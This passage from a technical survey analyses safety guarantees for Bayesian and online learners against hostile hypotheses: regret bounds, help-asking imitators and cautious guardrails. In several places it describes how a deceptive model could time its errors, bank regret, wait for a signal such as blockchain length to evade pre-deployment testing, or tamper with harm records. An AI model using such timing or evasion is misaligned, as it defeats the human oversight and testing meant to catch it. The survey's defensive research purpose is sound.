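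The limit is looser when the truth involves chance. Suppose a certain kind of round carries a 1 per cent risk of an accident under the true hypothesis, which is correct, and a 0.001 per cent risk under the hostile one. Each such round adds less than 0.1 bits to the learner's expected regret, so a 100-bit bound allows more than a thousand of them. Each round without an accident also slightly increases the hostile hypothesis's weight relative to the truth's. If the hostile hypothesis starts with 1,024 times the truth's weight and the first accident follows 100 accident-free rounds, it still has 74 per cent of their combined weight after the accident.

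### When the error can come

Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, explain why the theory gives so little information about when errors occur. For simple classes, such as repeated tosses of one coin, the typical error in round n is of order 1/√n. For a class that contains every computable hypothesis, only the total error has a bound, and no useful statement is possible about the error in any particular round.

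They do obtain a bound on future loss. Up to a constant, it is the number of bits needed to describe the truth given the data so far, plus the bits needed to describe the current round number. In one of their examples, every observation is the same 512 × 512 colour image. The ordinary bound allows about 6.3 million bits of loss, but after the learner has seen the image once, the bound on future loss is only a constant. Wentworth's advice works in cases like this because the early data contain everything the learner needs.

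But the term for the round number can't be removed. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov and Hutter, 2005) considers a sequence of n zeros followed by ones forever. When the first one appears, the universal mixture loses at least about as many bits as it takes to describe n, which is 20 or more for most numbers near a million.

The same arithmetic penalises a hostile program that must specify the round in which it errs. For an arbitrary round near the millionth, the penalty is a factor of about a million. In Xu's account, the program's simulated inhabitants choose the moment, so the program does not have to specify the round and avoids this penalty.

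### Saving up for an error

The limit of ten errors depends on realizability. Without it, a hostile hypothesis can gain weight by predicting well in routine rounds, then lose that weight by predicting badly in important ones. Christiano describes this strategy in *Online guarantees and AI control*, for a predictor known only to be at least as good as any human. Suppose the predictor can predict some trivial detail that looks random to people. It gains a point each time it gets the detail right and loses a point each time it gives a completely wrong answer to an important question. If there are more trivial details than important questions, it can get every important question wrong and still match the best human.

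Suppose the trivial detail gives a hostile hypothesis an advantage of 0.01 bits a round over an honest one. After 1,000 rounds it has gained 10 bits, enough to offset an error in which it gives the real outcome a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Its weight relative to the honest hypothesis then returns to its starting value, and the cycle can repeat. Over a million rounds it makes 1,000 such errors, and its regret relative to the honest hypothesis is zero.

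Bushnaq's learner with a time limit has this weakness if an exact simulation of the world takes too long to run. Its bound relative to the truth then also includes the accumulated difference between the truth and the best program within the limits, which can grow every round. A hostile program that closes part of this gap in routine rounds can use those gains to offset an error in a chosen round.

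Christiano's remedy is to compare the predictor with simple modifications of itself. One modification might follow the hostile hypothesis on trivial details and the honest one on important questions. This combination gains 10 bits on the hostile hypothesis with each chosen error and loses none between errors. If its prior weight is 2^−120, the learner can make only about a dozen such errors. Christiano calls the approach unsatisfying. The combination needs a rule for telling important questions from trivial ones, and it gains no weight unless the learner gets feedback on the important questions.

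### Low stakes and high stakes

All these calculations use log loss. If Hedge uses damage as its loss instead, with values from 0 to B, the learner can divide them all by B, apply the usual theorem and multiply the result by B:

regret ≤ B × √(T ln N / 2)

For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound on total regret is 186 when B, the largest possible loss in a round, is 1. If an ordinary mistake causes a loss of 1 and a catastrophe causes a loss of a million, the bound is about 186 million, which allows 185 catastrophes. The bound on average regret falls below 1 per round only after about 3.5 trillion rounds.

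Knowing that only one of the 10,000 rounds can be catastrophic helps surprisingly little. Hedge's proof can then use each round's own range of losses, but even with the best learning rate the regret bound is about 1.86 million, which is more than the loss from the catastrophe. That rate is about 0.0000074, so low that an expert which has lost 10,000 more than another in the ordinary rounds keeps 93 per cent of its weight relative to the other. To limit its regret from one round, the learner has to ignore almost everything it could learn from the rest. A higher rate would not help against a hostile expert, because such an expert does well in ordinary rounds.

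Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* separates low-stakes settings from the rest of the problem of building safe AI systems. A setting is low-stakes if people don't care much about any small number of decisions, only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Regret bounds are the right tool there because, although the system may do badly for a while when the inputs change, retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much.

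Christiano also defines the value of a decision as the expected result if the system makes that decision and behaves well in all later ones. Lasting damage therefore counts against the decision that caused it. This avoids a problem raised by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, that harm cancels out when the comparator has to play the same rounds the system has already damaged. The shortfalls from single decisions add up exactly to the difference between what the system achieves and what a well-behaved system would have achieved.

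Christiano's target for the total shortfall was of order ρk√T, where ρ is the most damage one decision can do, k is the delay and T is the number of decisions. With a delay of 100 decisions and a million decisions in all, the target is 100,000 times ρ, ignoring constants. If no decision puts more than a hundred-millionth of the total value at risk, meeting the target keeps the shortfall to at most 0.1% of that value. If one decision can destroy everything, the target is 100,000 times the total value, so meeting it doesn't rule out losing everything.

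Nobody can compute these values exactly, since the effects of some decisions take years to appear. Low stakes also don't guarantee safety. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do enormous harm there if people couldn't understand the steps.

Christiano says he doesn't quite know how to formulate the high-stakes half of the problem, in which a single decision can be catastrophic. One approach is to search for inputs on which the system would fail and train it on them before it makes real decisions. A hostile hypothesis could defeat the search by waiting for a signal that nobody can produce early, such as a public blockchain growing to a length it won't reach for several years. Other approaches have the learner ask for help when its hypotheses disagree, or make assumptions about which mistakes it can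 undo.

### Unused regret

In a discussion with Christiano about training AI systems on large numbers of small tasks, Wei Dai questioned how much a regret bound guarantees. Regret is relative to a class of hypotheses, so a learner with a tight bound can perform well for years and still fail badly when the inputs change, if no hypothesis in the class does well on the new ones. Christiano agreed that one needs a separate argument that some hypothesis in the class can do the tasks.

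Wei Dai then asked whether a learner could use up its allowance of errors during training, leaving little for afterwards. Christiano thought this completely infeasible. Nobody knows the exact size of the allowance, and the trainers would have to find every mistake the system could make. Wei Dai pointed out that if the allowance can't be used up in training, a learner whose regret is 1,000 below the bound could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without violating it.

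Christiano accepted this, and said that one would need 1,001 attempts to guarantee a good result, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of the training. He wanted the bound for work in which only the average matters. If a system's task is to test another system repeatedly for faults, a failure rate of 10 per cent spoils 10 per cent of the tests, but it doesn't make the other system 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe. Wei Dai, however, was worried about systems that need human feedback. If they made the errors that the regret bound still allowed only after deployment, people might be far too slow to correct them.

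### Feedback that comes late or never

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies a learner whose feedback takes longer and longer to arrive. The motivating case is using the results of smaller computations to predict the results of ones too large to run.

They use a series of fair coins to show that average regret is a poor measure in this setting. The learner predicts the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and sees each coin only after making all its predictions about it. The best forecast is always one half. There are two rival forecasters, whom they call gamblers. One always predicts heads with certainty, and the other always predicts tails with certainty. The table gives total squared error after six coins, or 111,111 predictions.

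| Forecaster | Sixth coin is heads | Sixth coin is tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always says one half | 27,778 | 27,778 |
| Always says heads | 0 to 11,111 | 100,000 to 111,111 |
| Always says tails | 100,000 to 111,111 | 0 to 11,111 |

However the sixth coin lands, one gambler finishes at least 16,667 ahead of the best forecaster, which is 15 per cent of the largest possible loss. The same happens after every coin. No learner can make its average regret shrink to zero, because that would require predicting the coins correctly. A learner that weights forecasters by their total losses will follow the leading gambler for the next million predictions, and half the time all million will be wrong. The gamblers are only overconfident, but the delay lets them repeatedly control the learner's predictions.

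Giving less weight to later losses, so that each coin counts about equally, solves this case but fails if the delays grow faster. Garrabrant and colleagues instead propose an algorithm called EvOp, which compares two forecasters as follows.

1. It finds a round in which their predictions clearly differ.
2. It waits for the outcome of that round and ignores every disagreement in the meantime.
3. It adds the difference between their losses to a running score and looks for the next disagreement.

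EvOp then copies the forecaster whose worst score against any rival is lowest. A gambler who wins the sixth coin now gets credit for one success instead of 100,000. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if some forecaster makes the best possible predictions from the available information, and all the outcomes it predicts eventually appear, EvOp's predictions converge to that forecaster's.

"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" calls its bounds on the speed of convergence "very, very weak" and says that its algorithm, EvOp, isn't practical. In the coin example, 20 tests take more than 10^19 rounds. EvOp also can't counter a hostile forecaster before the first outcome arrives, so if that takes a million rounds, the forecaster can err a million times.

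Partial feedback can do even more harm than delay. Chernov and Hutter also consider a version of the repeated-image example in which the learner never sees the image and learns only whether its guess was right. The learner may have to try every possible image, so if the truth takes 100 bits to describe, it can make about 2^100 errors instead of about 100. Christiano draws the same distinction in *Online guarantees and AI control*. Regret grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses if each outcome lets the learner score all of them, but it typically grows in proportion to that number if the learner has to follow a hypothesis to find out how good it is.

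For some questions, feedback can never exist. Christiano considers a system trained on questions people can answer and then used on questions they can't. The hypotheses "give the correct answer" and "give the answer people would give" agree on all the training data, and Solomonoff's learner might well settle on the second. Nobody could detect this with a test, because any test that separated the two hypotheses would also have served as training data. So even a hypothesis that isn't hostile can be wrong on exactly the questions people can't check.

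### Predictions that change the outcome

Wentworth pointed out an exception to his own argument. Solomonoff's guarantee covers computable worlds, but the learner isn't computable, so a world that contains the learner or reacts to its predictions can fall outside the guarantee. For example, someone could use a second copy of the learner to work out each forecast and arrange the opposite outcome.

Computable forecasters face the same difficulty. Chernov and Hutter show how to build a computable sequence of zeros and ones against any computable forecaster. At each step, the sequence takes an outcome to which the forecaster gave a probability below 0.52. The forecaster therefore loses at least 0.94 bits per step, close to the 1 bit it would lose by giving both outcomes equal probability. A mixture's regret bound still holds on such a sequence. But the program that generates the sequence has to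 run the forecaster first, so a learner with a time limit can easily lack any hypothesis that predicts the sequence well.

In other worlds, publishing a forecast can make it true. Suppose that whenever the published probability of a bank's failure exceeds one half, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. The probability of failure is 0.9 under a hostile hypothesis and 0.1 under an honest one. If the hostile hypothesis starts with 60 per cent of the weight, the published mixture forecast is 0.58, the bank fails, and the hypothesis's weight rises to 93 per cent. If it starts with 40 per cent, the forecast is 0.42, the bank survives, and the hypothesis's weight falls to 7 per cent.

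The regret bound holds in both cases and indicates no problem in either, because it compares the learner with its hypotheses on the outcomes that occurred, and the bank did fail. A hostile hypothesis in this position can do harm without sacrificing accuracy. It can gain weight from the forecast that causes the damage, and more feedback only increases that weight.

Christiano distinguishes two guarantees for a learner whose output may affect how people score it. Under the first, the learner does nearly as well as the best algorithm in the comparison class when the scores for each possible output are treated as fixed. The second accounts for how each output would change the scores. Christiano expects the first to be easier to achieve in most cases and more useful for controlling AI systems. Under the first guarantee, a forecaster gets no credit for making the bank easier to predict. But both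 forecasts about the bank come true when published, so the first guarantee alone doesn't determine which forecast the learner will choose.

Wentworth expected the problem of hostile hypotheses to disappear once researchers understood how a learner should reason about a world that contains the learner itself. Christiano doubted this and thought the problem would look the same for a learner that could consult the idealised device Kusum later used. Kusum's regret bound also limits only total loss, so a hostile hypothesis can still choose when to err.

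## Algorithms that ask for help when plausible hypotheses disagree

A hostile hypothesis can choose the round in which it errs, but its prediction in that round must differ from that of the honest hypothesis. A learner that still has the honest hypothesis on its list can detect the difference before it acts. In the chemical tank example, the mixture hid this disagreement by averaging a 99 per cent risk and a 1 per cent risk into 10.8 per cent. Several algorithms instead use the posterior to decide which hypotheses are plausible, and act without asking for help only as far as those hypotheses agree.

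### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a setting in which a learner may say "I don't know" instead of answering. An adversary picks an input in each round, and the learner sees the output only if it says "I don't know". If any answer is off by more than a fixed tolerance, the whole run is a failure. The aim is to keep the chance of failure below a chosen limit while saying "I don't know" as few times as possible.

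With a finite set of hypotheses and no noise, the learner can keep every hypothesis that fits the data, answer when they all agree and admit ignorance when they don't. Each time it admits ignorance, it is told the answer, which rules out at least one hypothesis, so with N hypotheses it admits ignorance at most N − 1 times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. The owner doesn't know who these two are, but must predict from the guest list whether a fight will break out. With 20 patrons there are 380 possible pairs, so the owner admits ignorance at most 379 times. A majority vote over the same pairs would make at most 8 mistakes.

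The gap can be much wider. Suppose the answer is yes only when certain switches out of 40 are all on, and the learner doesn't know which ones. A learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" about a million times.

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies the cases in between. With a million yes-or-no hypotheses, permitting one mistake reduces the number of times the learner may have to admit ignorance from 999,999 to about 2,000. The learner follows the majority when fewer than 1,000 hypotheses dissent and admits ignorance otherwise. Each admission then eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, and a wrong answer leaves fewer than 1,000. However, a hostile hypothesis could cause the one permitted mistake in the round that matters most.

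A learner that can abstain also does better if it knows what ordinary inputs look like. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) considers a stream of ordinary inputs into which an adversary inserts others. The learner is penalized for abstaining on ordinary inputs but not on inserted ones. If it knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, its errors over T rounds are of order d log T, where d measures the richness of the set of rules. If it doesn't, and the adversary chooses the insertions in advance, the best balance between mistakes and needless abstentions is of order √(dT). For d = 10 and T = 10,000, these are about 92 and 316, ignoring constant factors.

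### An imitator that acts on the lowest probability

Waiting for every hypothesis to agree doesn't work when the hypotheses give probabilities, because ordinary data rarely rule any of them out completely. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) uses posterior weights to decide which hypotheses to ignore. Its learner tries to act as a human demonstrator would, and each hypothesis is a model that gives a probability to every action the demonstrator might take. Each round has four steps.

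1. The learner updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule, using only actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability it queries the demonstrator, who chooses the action.

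Suppose the learner must imitate an expert operator at the chemical tank. The honest model has 10 per cent of the weight and gives a 1 per cent probability that the operator would open the tank. The hostile model has 90 per cent of the weight and puts that probability at 99 per cent. With α = 0.01 the learner keeps both models. It takes each action with the lowest probability that either model gives it, which is 1 per cent for opening the tank and 1 per cent for leaving it shut, and it queries the operator the other 98 per cent of the time. If the honest model is right, the total chance that the learner or the operator opens the tank is about 2 per cent. A learner that drew its action from the weighted mixture of the two models would open it 89 per cent of the time.

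The query probability doesn't depend on the weights as long as the learner keeps both models. If the honest model had a weight of one in a billion and α were one in ten billion, the learner would still query 98 per cent of the time, whereas the honest model would have almost no effect on the mixture. More generally, if the true model is among those kept, the learner's own probability of taking an action never exceeds the demonstrator's. Queries can add at most the demonstrator's probability again, so in any round a catastrophic action is at most twice as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge.

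### What the theorems guarantee

Earlier theory of imitation learning assumed that the learner practises in an environment that restarts, so its mistakes are not permanent. Cohen and colleagues allow an environment that never restarts and a demonstrator whose behaviour depends on the entire past. Their main assumption is realizability, meaning that the demonstrator's true policy belongs to a countable set of models, where it has prior weight w.

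Let A be the number of possible actions and θₜ the probability of a query in round t. The theorem that limits queries is

expected sum of θₜ³ over all rounds ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

The query probability must therefore shrink towards zero, although the total number of queries may still be infinite. If θₜ fell like 1/√t, for example, the sum of its cubes would stay below 3, but the learner would make about 2,000 queries in the first million rounds.

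The next theorem concerns the danger that the learner discards the true model:

probability of keeping the true model in every round ≥ 1 − α/w

With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the learner keeps the true model with a probability of at least 99 per cent. If it does, its action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. Cohen and colleagues measure the remaining gap by adding up the differences over all actions in each round, cubing that sum and adding the cubes over all rounds. The expected total is at most the query bound divided by 1 − α/w.

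Their strongest result covers whole courses of events. Suppose that a bad event would have probability p over t rounds if the demonstrator took every action, and that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Write s for the right-hand side of the query bound and R for t²s/(27p). With the learner in charge, the probability that the event happens while the learner keeps the true model is at most

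t²s / (log R − 3 log log(1 + R^(1/3)))³

As p approaches zero, so does this bound. Unlike a regret bound, it needs no cap on how much damage the event can do.

With two actions and the values of w and α above, s is about 4.8 × 10^15, so the query theorem would permit nearly five quadrillion rounds in which the learner is certain to query. Over 1,000 rounds, the last bound is below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than one in a number with millions of digits. Since α must be smaller than w, the query bound grows at least with the fourth power of 1/w, and dividing the prior weight by ten makes it 10,000 times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible. They suggest having the learner query in every round at first, which would usually raise the true model's weight before the learner acts alone.

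### The travel agency

The results of their toy experiment were far better than the theorem requires. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and describes a suitable restaurant for a client by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. There are three clients, and each wants a "yes" to each question with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of the demonstrator. At most one client needs a recommendation in any time step. A client quits if the recommendations so far fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own.

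With α = 10^−14, the learner averaged 486.75 ± 52.63 queries in 32,768 steps across 20 random seeds, and no client quit. That is about 1.5 per cent of the steps and 4 per cent of the expected number of requests. If the models start with equal weight, the theorem's upper bound is about 2 × 10^50.

At step 1,000 of one run, the kept models assigned probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44 to one combination of answers for the second client. The highest-ranked model assigned it 0.22, but the learner used the lowest value, 0.11, and left the remaining probability for queries.

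This test included the true model and no hostile ones. The wrong models gave fixed probabilities that differed from the truth at every request from the affected client, so ordinary queries steadily reduced their weight. A model that copies the demonstrator until a chosen round would not lose weight this way.

### How many queries hostile hypotheses can force

Cohen presented the algorithm in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post that applies it to learned models with goals of their own. The comments mostly discuss how demanding the algorithm would be. Christiano described a hard case with N hypotheses, one true and the rest bad, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. In one decision, which the learner can't identify beforehand, all the bad hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction. In each of the others, a different bad hypothesis wrongly predicts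 that the correct action would be catastrophic, while all the other hypotheses predict correctly.

In each decision, therefore, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others, and the learner can't tell whether it is a false alarm or the only trustworthy hypothesis left. The learner has to query about N times. With 1,000 hypotheses, a majority vote would make only one mistake, which would be the catastrophe.

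If the hypotheses have equal prior weights, N is one divided by the weight of the true hypothesis. Christiano guessed that a realistic model of a human might have a prior weight below 2^−100,000,000,000,000, which would make the number of queries absurdly large. Cohen agreed that in the worst case the number is at least inversely proportional to the prior weight, and added that the proved bound is worse. But Cohen thought this worst case was unrealistic for most of learning. If the learner's first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the true one will probably have predicted something else. Hypotheses are then eliminated quickly until all that remain can predict correctly but some will err later.

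Kosoy proposed an algorithm that separates these phases. It assumes that there are two possible actions, that the human always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the hypotheses make definite predictions. The designer knows that the true hypothesis has prior weight of at least δ and that hostile hypotheses have combined prior weight of at most ε. The learner starts by discarding every hypothesis with prior weight below δ. In each round, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict each action.

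- If one action leads by more than ε, or no surviving hypothesis predicts the other, the learner takes that action.
- Otherwise it queries the human.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and the surviving weights are 0.60 for one action and 0.38 for the other. Even if all the hostile weight supported the leading action, the remaining hypotheses would still favour it, so the learner takes it. If the weights were 0.495 and 0.490, hostile hypotheses could be responsible for the lead, so the learner would query.

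While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the two sides are nearly equal whenever the algorithm makes a query, so the answer eliminates about half the weight. This can happen about log(1/ε) times. After that, each query eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight at least δ, so about ε/δ more queries are possible. The table gives rough totals.

| Hostile weight ε | Least weight of the truth δ | Queries that halve the weight | Later queries |
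|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 7 | 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 17 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 × 2^−100 | 7 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

The first two rows give the truth the same prior weight but require very different numbers of queries. A low prior weight on the truth is workable if hostile hypotheses have equally low weight. In the last row, a human answering a billion queries a second would need about 40 trillion years.

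Christiano accepted that this settles the number of queries for a predictable human. For a human whose actions involve chance, he expected something like (ε/δ)², so 1,000 queries would become a million. He also worried about the amount of computation, because this algorithm might have to run ε/δ hypotheses, while efficient learning methods probably run one most of the time. Kosoy's analysis also assumes that a query is always safe, which Christiano doubted because many well-behaved systems might stop to ask at the same moment.

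### The dispute over the ratio

Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio ε/δ of 2^100 or more. If a good model of a human takes a trillion bits, a hundred bits is one ten-billionth of its length, so it would not be surprising if the intended model were a hundred bits longer than a hostile one.

Cohen's best guess was that the intended model is shorter than a hostile one. A hostile model must compute both the truth and when to depart from it, so the part that computes the truth should be a simpler model by itself. Christiano replied that a part can be longer than the whole when written out separately. A short program can generate a long one and run it, and since humans are compressible, the shortest model of a human probably has this form. One could try to compress the intended model in the same way, but Christiano thought this was the real difficulty.

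Cohen then pointed out that a large ratio need not mean many queries, because a single hostile hypothesis with 2^100 times the weight of the truth takes only one query to expose. Christiano answered, and Cohen conceded, that if one hostile program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, around 2^100 others are also shorter, because anyone can add meaningless bits to it.

Kosoy at first argued that a simulation hypothesis could be that much shorter than ordinary physics only if it explained our world far better, in which case people should conclude that they live in a simulation and have bigger problems than AI. Christiano objected that the shortest program that predicts well on a given computer may work by reasoning about what matters for prediction, which is no evidence that reality works that way. Kosoy later withdrew the argument, accepting that a hostile simulation hypothesis could have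 shorter bridge rules because it could explain why the learner is at a point worth attacking.

As a remedy, Kosoy proposed a different prior, which draws the laws of physics from the universal prior but generates the bridge rules with a large, randomly wired machine. Every hypothesis would then get complicated bridge rules with almost no complexity penalty, so the hostile one would lose its advantage. Christiano feared that an attacker would exploit any remaining gap, while Kosoy expected most flaws in a prior to help true and hostile hypotheses about equally, but neither could calculate the ratio between the two.

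### Whether hostile hypotheses would spread out their errors

The number of queries also depends on when hostile hypotheses err. A set of 1,000 forces 1,000 queries if each errs in a different round, but only ten if they all err in the same ten rounds.

Cohen expected attacks to cluster because some moments are much more valuable to an attacker than others. Spreading out would help hostile hypotheses as a group by exhausting the human's patience, but a hypothesis that errs in a less valuable round would hurt itself for no gain. Christiano thought that competition would spread them out anyway. If a valuable moment has a 99.99 per cent chance of a query, an attacker does better to choose a less valuable moment when no query is likely. By this reasoning, a learner willing to make a billion queries against two billion competent attackers should expect to lose at least half of what the two-billionth-best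 opportunity is worth to an attacker.

Cohen answered that the algorithm is never unguarded, because disagreement itself triggers a query. If α is low enough for the learner to keep an honest model, any hypothesis with enough weight to matter will trigger a query whenever it errs. A hostile hypothesis would have its best chance of doing harm if it erred only after the operators had lost patience and raised α. This reply is convincing about safety, but it doesn't establish a limit on the number of queries. Cohen was content to judge the burden of querying by the long-run share of rounds with a query.

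Another commenter suggested that hostile hypotheses could match the true model's predictions until the learner dropped that model, then all err together. But matching its predictions doesn't change its weight relative to theirs. Cohen noted that the inverse of the true model's posterior weight never rises on average, so the learner is very unlikely to drop it if α is low enough. The danger is that the designer sets α too high from the start, since nobody knows the true model's prior weight.

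### Imitation as a limit on another agent

An imitator can also constrain a system trained to do more than imitate. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and add a penalty for departing from a base model that predicts text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can be weak when the base model is a Bayesian mixture that imitates trusted people.

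For every hypothesis about those people, the mixture also contains a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that they will pursue the agent's reward. If the event and the switch take 50 bits to describe, the variants hold at least about 2^−50 of the weight, and they lose none of it before the event. The agent can wait for the event and then act as the variants predict, with a penalty of about 50 bits over its lifetime. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

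The help-asking imitator would block this route. If the trusted people would never take an action and the learner keeps the true model of them, the lowest probability that any of its models gives that action is zero, however many variants favour it. The paper describes the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". This could not be tested on a real system because the exact algorithm takes too much computation.

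### Judging an action by the most cautious hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) applies a similar idea to risk. Before an agent acts, a guardrail estimates the probability of harm under the most cautious hypothesis that is still plausible, and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a limit. The paper compares the hypotheses to a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. A vote could overrule that person, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct one.

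Their simpler result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail picks the hypothesis with the largest value of

posterior weight × probability of harm

After enough observations, the harm probability under this hypothesis is at least the true one. The proof relies on the true hypothesis eventually having the highest posterior weight. A rival can then have a larger product of weight and harm probability only if it assigns harm a higher probability. For example, if the true hypothesis has weight 0.6 and harm probability 0.05, its product is 0.03. A rival with weight 0.1 and harm probability 0.9 has a product of 0.09, so the guardrail uses 0.9, which is overcautious but safe.

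The result doesn't specify how many observations are enough. If each observation favours the truth over a rival by 0.01 bits on average, and the truth starts 10 bits behind, the truth needs about 1,000 observations to catch up. Until then the guardrail can fail badly. If the honest hypothesis in the tank example had a weight of only 0.001, its product would be about 0.001 and the hostile one's about 0.01, so the guardrail would report a 1 per cent risk. The theorem also requires every hypothesis to give a different distribution for a single observation, so it excludes a hostile hypothesis that copies the truth until a chosen round.

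The other results drop these restrictions. Let w again be the prior weight of the truth, and let f be an acceptable probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − f, the posterior weight of the truth never falls below f × w. If w is 0.01 and f is 0.05, for example, this floor is 0.0005 and holds with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Dividing the largest product by the floor gives an upper limit on the true probability of harm, but the limit is often too high to be useful. If the largest product is 0.01, the limit is 20, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1.

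A better limit uses the imitation learner's rule for keeping hypotheses. If α is less than f × w, then with probability at least 1 − f, in every round and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any kept hypothesis

With α = 0.0004, the guardrail at the tank keeps the honest hypothesis whether its weight is 0.1 or 0.001. In both cases it reports a 99 per cent risk and rejects the action, however long the hostile hypothesis has waited.

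### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game where an agent chooses among ten levers for up to 25 turns. Each lever has ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add to the average payoff, so there are 1,024 hypotheses about the list. Payoffs vary randomly around that average. If a payoff exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the levers with the highest average payoffs are also the most dangerous.

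Over 10,000 games, the results depended strongly on α. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, which kept both explosions and reward low. In between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the mixture's probability of harm, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. To guarantee a failure probability of 5 per cent with equal prior weights, α would have to be below about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range.

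The risk limit also mattered. Even a guardrail given the true hypothesis allowed many explosions when its limit was 10 per cent a turn, because taking a 10 per cent risk 25 times gives a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion.

Another test measured how often the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For large α it usually was, much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of one half, the estimate was usually too low, so the high overall rate came from safer actions. The game contained no hostile hypotheses, so it is a better test of caution's drawbacks than of its benefits.

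### What the guardrail leaves open

A cautious agent lets any hypothesis it keeps stop an action, so a hostile hypothesis can stop useful actions by predicting harm from them. In the imitation learner, a false alarm leads to a query, and the answer is evidence against the hypothesis that caused the alarm. A guardrail that only blocks the action may never produce evidence that the alarm was false. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents an agent that hands control to a mentor when its expected reward drops too low.

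A different problem arises if the learner sees only records of harm. "Harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" predict the same data while the records are accurate, so their relative weight doesn't change. If someone tampers with the records, the new data favour "harm was recorded". With a small enough α, the guardrail will probably still keep both hypotheses until the first failure, so it could block the first act of tampering if the true hypothesis counts tampering as harm.

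Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to compute the posterior, how to find the most cautious hypothesis quickly and how to turn a written definition of harm into something a hypothesis can predict. They suggest that neural networks could approximate these calculations, but an agent might then learn to exploit the approximation's errors. A separate question is whether networks can supply several plausible hypotheses at all.

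The forum essay *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* focuses on realizability. If the true hypothesis is missing from the list, the theorem guarantees nothing, not even approximately. The essay argues that checking whether it is there would require the same assurance about the system's model of the world that the theorem was meant to provide. This is somewhat too strong, since the true hypothesis only has to be on the list and nobody has to identify it. But to choose α, the designer also needs a lower limit on its prior weight. In Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the hope is that the list contains the correct hypothesis, or at least the best one that humans could assemble from existing theories, but the theorem covers only the first case.

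The essay also objects that the proofs need a countable set of hypotheses. This objection matters less, because the set of all computer programs is countable, as Cohen and colleagues note for their imitation learner.

A later safety argument from Bengio's group shifts attention from the posterior to the network that approximates it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a predictor whose training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the odds of harm too far above those of staying silent. They prove that

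probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous before training, at any level of training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They have not measured either number, but they argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, or very large ones, and that C is small because training has no direct reason to favour such patterns.

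They measure safety against the exact posterior and leave open whether that posterior reflects the relevant dangers. Unlike the 2024 guardrail, this one uses the predictor's estimate of the averaged posterior probability and does not search for the most cautious hypothesis. If a hostile hypothesis holds 90 per cent of the exact posterior, as in the tank example, a predictor that reports a 10.8 per cent risk has done what it was trained to do.

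## Guarantees for agents whose actions cannot be undone

A forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever it predicts, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. A hypothesis can therefore avoid refutation by predicting disaster from the one action that would test it. If the agent avoids that action because of the prediction, the hypothesis can keep its weight and control the agent indefinitely. The hostile hypotheses in earlier sections had to make an error to do harm, and they lost weight when someone checked the error.

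### A prior that keeps the agent obedient

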